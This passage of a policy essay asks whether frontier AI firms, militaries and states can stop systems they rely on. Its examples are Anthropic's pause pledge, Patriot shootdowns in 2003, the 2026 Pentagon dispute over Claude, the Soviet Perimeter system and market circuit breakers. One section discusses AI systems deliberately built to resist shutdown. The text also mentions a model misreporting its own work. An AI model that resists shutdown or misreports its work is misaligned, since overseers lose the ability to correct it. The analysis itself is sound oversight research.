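For selection to work as in the first row of the table, firms must stop repeatedly, their losses must last, and nothing can offset those losses. The best-known evidence against the argument is Anthropic's growth while it held the pledge. The company reported annualised revenue of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. OpenAI, which began much larger, grew by a smaller multiple over that period. Less than two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion, so the pledge had not kept investors away.

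This shows that a firm can prosper while it promises to stop, but not that it can prosper after it stops. There is no public sign that the original pledge ever forced Anthropic to halt training. Investors may have thought it never would, or that the company would change the rule first. The pauses of 2026 are a better test because they were real and there were several. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused, which reduced what either could lose to the other, and it is too early to see any lasting damage.

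A reputation for caution may also help a firm to recruit. Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. That is a large advantage in an industry short of researchers. But SignalFire did not isolate the reason, and shares in a fast-growing company also attract people. If caution does help with hiring, weakening the pledge may make it harder for Anthropic to recruit.

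Liability could offset the penalty for pausing if firms that keep going pay for the accidents they cause. To cancel a 10% disadvantage on average, a firm that never stops would have to face, for example, a one-in-five chance each period of an accident that halves its size. Current law probably imposes far less liability than this. Careful firms would also bear part of the damage, through the industry-wide backlash that Anthropic described to investors.

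The argument is also weaker because there are only about half a dozen frontier developers. With so few firms, luck can easily outweigh selection, and one unusually good model may help a firm more than several pauses hurt it. Hendrycks's reasoning applies better to AI systems, which exist in many versions that developers replace within months.

Buyers who pay for reliability are less certain to reward a firm for being willing to stop. A bank may well prefer a supplier that delays a new model until it stops misreporting its own work, but the bank also wants the model it already uses to be available every morning. Anthropic's 2023 promise suited such a customer because it offered to pause new models while keeping the old ones running. A supplier that might shut down a deployed model on suspicion would find it harder to sell to that bank, even if its products were safer.

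## Military AI in wartime: Patriot in 2003 and Claude in 2026

Armed forces have even more reason than commercial customers to want a system to stay on, because an enemy may attack while it is off. Switching it off in wartime can lead to deaths, and the enemy is trying to increase the harm. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army kept its Patriot air defence system in automatic mode after a Patriot battery shot down a friendly aircraft. In 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Claude immediately but gave the military six months to comply.

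### Why standing down is hard

Some military systems are automatic because people are too slow. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the AI policy group ARI, lists several that can select and attack targets without a human under defined conditions, including Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system and the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range. A crew that turns off the automation still has to do the same job in the same few seconds or minutes.

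The crew may also have forgotten how to operate manually. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* that people who mostly monitor an automated system lose the skill to control it and are slower to notice and correct a fault. The longer a force relies on automation, the worse its manual alternative becomes. Other equipment and staff may also depend on the system's output, and commanders may not discover all of these dependencies until they switch it off.

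A small example shows how quickly an attack can overwhelm manual control. Suppose the computer still tracks each incoming missile and aims the interceptor, and the crew only has to check the track and approve the launch. The crew has 60 seconds to approve each launch, about as long as one Patriot crew had in 2003 before it shot down a British aircraft. If all the missiles appear at once, these are the results:

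| Time to check each track | Launches approved in 60 seconds | Missed out of 4 | Missed out of 10 | Missed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 15 seconds | 4 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 2 | 8 | 18 |

A crew that checks more carefully shoots down fewer friendly aircraft but lets more missiles through. The timing of the attack matters as much as its size. At 15 seconds per check, the crew could approve launches against all ten missiles if they appeared at even intervals over two minutes. An enemy who learns that the defenders have switched to manual control therefore has a reason to fire all its missiles at once.

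The example also makes manual control look better than it is, because the computer still does everything except make the final decision. Hawley thinks the details of engaging a ballistic missile are too complex and happen too fast for people to handle directly. He wants crews to be wary of automation, but warns that a crew that trusts it too little could fail against a large attack.

### How Patriot's automatic mode works

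Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise a launch, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement. Patriot's designers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is heavier and the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another.

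When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war overconfident and then reduced its crews' training and experience. He argued for caution in 1992, by his account without success.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all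 over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent met them.

Several other safeguards failed at the same time. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

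The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired. A person approved the launch, but training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

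Commanders then partially shut the system down by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which gave commanders time for a second look.

In 2003, electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so returning the launchers to ready also restored the computer's ability to fire them, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Semi-automatic mode would have kept readying a launcher separate from firing it, but would have slowed the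 response to a real missile.

### Why the batteries stayed on

Commanders probably kept Patriot on after the first shootdown because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, which Patriot was there to stop. The coalition was also worried about chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The two shootdowns killed three people, and a single missile hitting a crowded base could have killed many more.

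But the military had other options besides running Patriot in automatic mode or going without it. The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to this war. In 30 days, Patriot had nine missile engagements, while the coalition made some 41,000 flights. The Board thought that the 60 or so deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of one in a million would then be enough to cause a few mistaken engagements. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

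Nine missiles in 30 days is about one every three days, so attacks of the kind that overwhelm a crew in the table above were rare or absent. Commanders could not have known this in advance, but the low rate suggests that more manual control would have harmed the coalition's defense less than the system's designers assumed.

The Board also blamed the poor performance of the military's encrypted identification system, which had already shown up in training exercises, and weak data links that could leave a battery "very much alone." It recommended fixing both and giving operators more control over major actions. That would require new software, displays and training, which a crew could not improvise during a war.

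After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, went much further and barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively "took Patriot out of the fight." The restriction did no harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but Hawley attributes this to luck.

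This is evidence that a military will nearly shut down an important weapon in wartime. But it did so only after a second friendly aircraft was lost, and the people who decided also controlled the aircraft at risk. An army commander whose troops were within range of the missiles might have decided differently.

### Claude's work for the Pentagon

Claude raises different problems from Patriot because nobody has to approve a missile launch within a minute to use a language model for intelligence analysis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some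 intelligence collection. A federal appeals court order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), says the military used Claude "in connection with various military operations."

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that the people who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

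On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as essential rather than as a security risk.

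### Days for civilians, six months for the military

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same afternoon and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

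Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude much sooner. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives," which suggests that it did not yet know what relied on Claude.

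The military had more work to do to remove Claude, because contractors supplied it with products that contained Claude or that they had built with Claude's help. The contractors' trade associations told the court that members would have to re-engineer some of these products. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it for operations. Anthropic had needed 18 months to get clearance to support classified projects, though a rival that already had clearance could start much sooner.

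Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth had said that many other suppliers were available. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. OpenAI's agreement does not show how quickly its models took over Claude's classified work or whether they did it as well as Claude had.

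The military continued to use Anthropic's models after the order because Hegseth had told the company to keep providing its services during the transition. The United States was then at war with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using such tools and said humans made the final decisions. That confirmation alone does not establish that Claude was one of the tools.

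The evidence is better for the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon. According to news reports the court cites, the NSA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April, and Anthropic engineers were reportedly working there by June. So part of the Pentagon appears to have adopted a new Anthropic model soon after the department ordered the removal of all the company's products.

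### The two court cases

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban and one designation on 26 March, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found no sign that the government genuinely feared sabotage. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" to a contract.

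The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which reviewed the other designation, declined to suspend it on 8 April. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict." On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but that the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

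Both cases concern who can stop a military AI system. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government backed away from the claim. The appeals court majority relied instead on the worry that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

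If the majority's view stands, an AI company that reserves the right to refuse some military uses risks losing its defence business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company facing such losses has good reason to promise the military that it will never interrupt service.

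### Need, replacement time and politics

People who say the military "can't" switch a system off may mean that the military would be defenceless without it, that replacing it would take time, or that nobody wants to take the blame for switching it off. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

Operational need was strongest for Patriot, because a battery that could not fire left people exposed to missiles. The need for Claude is harder to judge. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" but also said he had other suppliers, and the Pentagon planned to replace Claude with another AI system rather than go without one.

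Commanders could not replace Patriot in the middle of a short war, so they could only change how crews used it. Claude could be replaced, but the six months allowed don't measure how long that takes, because Trump chose the figure on the day he announced the ban, before any agency had reported what it would need. Removal was apparently still under way in late September, after the 180 days had run out, although Lin's injunction may have interrupted it.

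Politics probably favored keeping Patriot running, but it was the reason for stopping Claude. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the officer and crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An officer who kept the launchers off and let an Iraqi missile through would probably have faced worse. In Claude's case, the government objected to Anthropic's restrictions and public statements, not to a fault in Claude, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the government would give up a useful system that seemed to be malfunctioning.

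Anthropic argued in court that it made no sense to call Claude a security risk and then require its use for six more months. The Pentagon could answer that an installed model does not change, so the danger would lie in future versions. That answer is consistent with the appeals court's reasoning, but not with the Pentagon's original warning about a shutdown in the middle of an operation.

### Can forces train to do without?

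Armed forces often plan for equipment to fail, and Patriot's history gives some support to those who think they could do the same with AI. The system came with a semi-automatic mode, which the Army's original guidance preferred. The Air Force still controlled Patriot launches in 2017, when Hawley wrote, so the United States had accepted a slower and more supervised system for 14 years. A force that practises manual control would lose less by switching the automation off, which would give an enemy less of an advantage.

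After 2003, the Army began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added incidents like those in Iraq to the training. But Hawley found that the courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Simulators are of limited help because they can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene.

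Training also cannot make a crew fast enough for every attack. In the example above, cutting each check from 15 seconds to 10 raises the number of launches from four to six, which is still too few against ten missiles. Adding crews could help more, if the system has enough control stations for them. ARI argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, so the military would need to ask for a workable manual mode before buying the system.

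A manual fallback is probably easier to keep for Claude's work than for Patriot's. Intelligence analysts managed without Claude until 2024, and many of them still work for the same agencies. They would be slower without it, but they would not have to finish within a minute. This advantage will shrink as agencies hire people who have never done the job without AI, unless the agencies make them practise working without it.

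## Launch on warning and the Soviet Perimeter system

Commanders in wartime may hesitate to switch off a useful weapon, but they usually want to be able to. A nuclear-armed state, however, may deliberately give up some of its ability to stand down. If an enemy could win by striking first, or by killing the few people who can order retaliation, a response that nobody can call off may deter that enemy better than one that depends on a leader's survival. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter.

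### Why a state might bind itself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would do no good. Once a country's cities have been destroyed, launching its missiles will not bring them back, so an attacker may expect the survivors to give in. The country can make its threat believable by removing its own choice beforehand, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The enemy then has the last chance to avoid disaster. A player who visibly cannot stop has the same advantage in the game of chicken.

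The commitment works only if the enemy learns of it in time and can still avoid setting it off. If the enemy doesn't know, or if a false alarm sets it off, the commitment can cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

Suppose an attacker values a successful first strike at 10 and puts the harm from retaliation at 100. It expects to gain by attacking if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If only the leader can order retaliation, and has a 5% chance of surviving, an attack is worth 5 on average. If a backup crew will launch half the time when the leader is dead, the chance of retaliation rises to 52.5%, and the attack is worth −42.5. A fully automatic backup would lower that to −90, but the attacker was already deterred. Even a crew that refused nine times in ten would deter it. So a state can often deter an attack without removing people from the decision, provided the attacker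 knows about the backup.

### From detection to impact

A state can also protect its ability to retaliate through *launch on warning*, which means firing its missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This saves missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it bases an irreversible decision on sensor data.

According to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a submarine-launched one takes about 15. In the American procedure, satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, usually within a minute or so. Officers compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack is real. Aides then call the president and describe the options. After the president decides, the order has to reach the missile crews, who check its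 codes and launch.

If everything except the president's decision takes nine minutes, a 30-minute missile flight leaves 21 minutes to decide, a 15-minute flight leaves six, and a ten-minute flight leaves one minute. Lowther and McGiffin think a president may have six minutes at most. Soviet leaders faced a similar problem after the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Thompson (2009) reports in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that Kremlin planners expected 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact.

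### Four false alarms

Both sides' warning systems reported attacks that were not happening:

| Date and country | What appeared | Cause | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A large Soviet missile attack | Simulated attack data had entered the live warning system | Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Changing numbers of incoming missiles | A faulty computer chip | The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
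| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Several missiles launched from the United States | Software misread a satellite's signal in difficult lighting | The duty officer found no visual confirmation and reported a false alarm |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | An unidentified rocket launched from Norway | A scientific rocket, of which the radar operators had probably received no notice | The rocket flew towards the North Pole, and no account has leaders authorising a launch |

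The duty officer in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and there is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it. Podvig also doubts President Boris Yeltsin's claim to have used his nuclear briefcase during the 1995 incident. Some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated it to him the next day.

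Petrov's first reason is sound in peacetime but much weaker in a crisis. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once every two years and a real attack once a century. About one alarm in 50 would be real. But in a week when the chance of attack is 10%, the chance of a false alarm is still only about 1%, so an alarm that week would be real about nine times in ten. Leaders would therefore find a false alarm hardest to dismiss in a crisis, when a mistake is most likely to start a war. These four alarms are limited evidence of what would happen in a crisis, because they all came when leaders had no other sign that an attack was imminent.

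### Did the Soviet Union plan to launch on warning?

Podvig argues that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Planners considered it in the late 1960s but chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Their radars could not detect missiles early enough to make an earlier launch safe, and they expected enough of their own missiles to survive. In one document, the military assumed that only about 15% of its mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 American targets. In the early 1980s, the military began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, though not before the first warheads had exploded.

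In peacetime, the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order. If an alarm seemed credible, the leaders could send a *preliminary command*, which connected the system but launched nothing. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before the leaders decided whether to launch. The leaders might hold back if, for instance, only one warhead had exploded, perhaps by accident.

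Blair (2014), a former American missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, writes instead that the Soviets followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning. Blair and Podvig may partly mean different things, since Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning. Russia's published doctrine now mentions the option. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after reliable data shows that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that Russia may have written this to make attackers less certain, and that it doesn't show which option commanders would prefer.

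### How Perimeter worked

A state can wait until after an attack to retaliate only if somebody survives to give the order. By the late 1970s, Soviet leaders feared a *decapitation strike*, an attack that would kill them before they could respond. The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) made Perimeter widely known, told Daily Kos (2009) that American officials encouraged this fear. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive that made the Soviet leadership a target, and officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know.

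The United States had the same problem and dealt with it mainly by giving authority to more people. Presidents granted some generals and admirals conditional permission to launch, and for three decades the Air Force kept in the air a command aircraft that could send launch orders. Blair writes that the Soviet leadership found such delegation unacceptable because its political system concentrated control at the top.

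Much of the public knowledge of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications officer who helped finish it in 1984. He cautiously gave details to Blair in the early 1990s, and Blair revealed the system in the *New York Times*. Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich, describes these steps:

1. A senior leader switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
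3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks its communication links with the General Staff. If any link still works, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

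The command rockets replace the radio masts and cables that an attack would have destroyed. In a test of the whole chain on 13 November 1984, a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about 40 minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan (Smith, *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*). Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

Hoffman describes a simpler version, in which three or four officers in a bunker check for themselves whether the leader has switched the system on, whether contact with the leadership has been lost, and whether there is evidence of nuclear strikes. Podvig uses the name Perimeter for the command rockets alone. In his account, the preliminary command authorises a reserve command post to launch if much the same conditions are met.

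### How automatic it was, and whether it still works

Sources disagree mainly about the fourth step. Hoffman says that Soviet planners designed a fully automatic version, the original "Dead Hand," and rejected it as too risky. Yarynich also told Thompson that the high command had turned down several designs that needed no human involvement. According to *Key points from The Dead Hand, David E. Hoffman*, Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, has claimed that the automatic version was deployed and still is.

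Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War contradicted each other. In 1992, Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically once sensors were triggered. A year later, the weapons designer Viktor Surikov said that the military had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s in which officials discussed an automatic mode that leaders would activate in a dangerous period, after telling the adversary they were doing so. The idea did not have enough support from the leadership, and the system never operated that way. These documents are probably the best evidence available because they were written at the time. But Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had. A crew under orders to launch whenever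 the conditions were met would have worked much like an automatic system.

Part of the dispute is about what "automated" means. RAND, an American research institute, calls Perimeter automated because it allows a launch without commands from national leaders. A system in which a crew in a bunker makes the decision would also fit that description.

Perimeter still seems to be in service, though the evidence comes largely from Russian officers, who have good reason to want enemies to believe it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was working. Interfax, a news agency, said in a November 2018 report relayed by Russian Defense Policy that Russia had modernised it. Podvig told Thompson in 2009 that it had become "just another cog in the machine." Its reputation still has some effect. When former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in a post in summer 2025,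 President Trump announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

### Did Perimeter make the world safer?

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the main purpose of Perimeter was to restrain Soviet leaders. Zheleznyakov said it was there "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists." Without Perimeter, a leader who received an uncertain warning had to either launch at once, perhaps because of a malfunction, or wait, perhaps until it was too late. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait and still be sure of retaliation. If the warning proved false, the system would stand down.

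The argument makes sense because sensors can confirm an explosion at home far more reliably than a launch thousands of kilometres away. How much difference Perimeter made depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. If Podvig is right, they already planned to wait for explosions, and Perimeter made that plan more dependable. If Blair is right, Perimeter gave them an alternative to a more dangerous policy, which they also kept. No public record shows a leader switching Perimeter on in a crisis and choosing to wait.

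The best-known objection is that a secret deterrent cannot deter. In the example above, an attacker who has never heard of the backup still puts the chance of retaliation at 5% and strikes. Yarynich thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity," Hoffman recalled in an obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012). Hoffman believes it made the Cold War more dangerous because American planners did not know what an attack on Moscow could set off. Even if the Soviet Union feared that the United States would find a way to disable Perimeter, it could have announced that the system existed without revealing where it was, much as Washington told Moscow about its airborne command posts. Secrecy interfered less with Perimeter's other purpose, restraining Soviet leaders, because only they needed to know about the system for that.

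A separate danger is that the Dead Hand falsely indicates an attack, which RAND lists as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. This is unlikely because leaders must have switched the system on, the sensors must report an explosion, and every link to the General Staff must fail. But a single nuclear bomb in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist group, could set off the sensors and cut the links at the same moment. Surviving leaders might choose not to retaliate for one explosion, but the bunker crew could not ask them.

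Yarynich replied that the crew "can" launch but does not have to. Soviet officers sometimes disregarded their equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 rocket-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and Podvig writes that all but one recognised the mistake and ignored it. But those officers could see that it was an ordinary day, while a Perimeter crew would have a checklist, signs of a nuclear attack and nobody to call. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in the bunker, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

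The crew's isolation also means leaders lose control of how a war ends. Hoffman's book, as quoted in The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, stresses that the officers would be unable to contact the outside world or negotiate. Even if the attacker wanted to stop after its first missiles, nobody on the Soviet side could agree to it.

### AI in nuclear command

Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States might need its own version of Perimeter, based on AI. They argued that hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre in flight, and cruise missiles that are hard to detect might leave the president too little time to act. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. The AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They note that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because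 the system would assess the attack and determine the response itself.

They treat this as one of four options and say that choosing among them is not their main concern. The other three are building forces that can absorb a first strike, striking first when intelligence indicates a coming attack, and putting American missiles close enough to rivals to push them into arms control. They also concede that AI would help only "to a small degree" with the shortage of time, and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as it can learn the board game Go.

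The last point is a serious problem for their proposal. An AI system trained on simulated attacks could easily mistake another simulation for a real attack, and simulated data caused the 1979 alarm. Their plan also reverses the purpose that Perimeter's defenders describe, which was to let leaders wait until warheads had exploded. The AI system would have to act before then. The first of the four options is closer to Perimeter's purpose, because a president whose forces and chain of command can survive a strike has less reason to hurry.

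O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue." Field (2019) noted in *Strangelove redux* the proposal's "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. In September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly favoured military AI, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

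In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," the first time their countries had jointly done so. Russia was not part of the statement, which includes no way of checking what either side builds. In 2026, still no treaty required human control of nuclear launches.

The wording is also broad enough to permit Perimeter as Hoffman describes it, since officers in the bunker make the final decision. It would equally permit a system in which AI identifies an attack, recommends a response and gives the president two minutes to approve it. The president would have formal control but little means of finding out whether the AI was wrong. In 1979, officers ended the alarm by checking the original sensor data. An agreement that protected the time and separate data needed for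 such a check would probably prevent more accidents than a promise that a person will authorize any launch.

### AI systems built to resist being stopped

A state might build an AI system to survive an enemy's attempts to shut it down. If the system defended the country's power grid and retaliated against cyberattacks, for example, the state might keep copies in several places, let it act when it lost contact with headquarters, and require several officials to approve a shutdown. All of these precautions would also make it slower for the state to shut the system down if it malfunctioned. But making the system easier to shut down could help an enemy who had stolen the officials' codes.

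Perimeter's design offers a partial solution. It stayed off until a crisis, and it was supposed to stand down if the General Staff was still in contact. An AI system with both features would be safer than one that ran all the time and treated every lost connection as an attack. But the stand-down feature works only while communications do, and a malfunctioning AI system might itself have disrupted them.

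The deterrence argument applies to few AI systems. A nuclear threat succeeds if nobody has to carry it out, whereas most AI systems are valuable because people use them. A company would gain little by making its chatbot impossible to withdraw. It might hope that a rival would give way, as in the game of chicken, but the rival could make the same commitment, and then neither could stop. The engineers with the suspect coding assistant also have days to investigate, and they can restart the product if they were wrong to stop it, while a government that has lost its missiles and its leaders cannot try again.

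The argument that Perimeter acted as a restraint is more widely useful, because it concerns what makes it possible to wait. Soviet leaders could hold back if they trusted that they would still be able to respond later. A company can get the same assurance from an older model that customers will accept, and an army may get it from a crew that has practised working by hand. Neither fallback requires building a system that cannot be stopped.

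## Stock-market circuit breakers as a model for a coordinated halt

American stock exchanges have agreed in advance when they will stop trading, whereas Perimeter's designers wanted retaliation to go ahead even if the country's leaders were dead. If share prices fall far enough in one day, a *market-wide circuit breaker* suspends trading on every exchange at once, so none of them loses business to the others. Several proposals for AI resemble this arrangement, but exchanges have an easier problem because they can measure a fall in prices every second and usually need to stop for only 15 minutes.

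### Why an exchange does not lose by stopping

Investors can trade most American shares on more than a dozen exchanges, so if one exchange stopped alone, orders would go to the others within a fraction of a second. Something similar happened on 6 May 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many falling shares under its own rule. Other exchanges were free to ignore its slowed quotes and keep trading.

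In the two-firm model, a common halt removes both reasons to continue. An exchange doesn't suffer the competitive penalty, L, because its rivals have closed too, and it can't gain A by running alone. Once the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approves the exchanges' rules, the law requires the exchanges to follow them. The halt would therefore hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. No executive has to decide in the middle of a crash whether to close, and customers have no reason to think a closed exchange is in worse trouble than the rest.

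Exchanges still lose the fees they would have earned, but 15 minutes is less than 4% of a trading day.

### How the US rule works

The trigger is the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. The rule compares its current value with the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 am to 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
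| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day.

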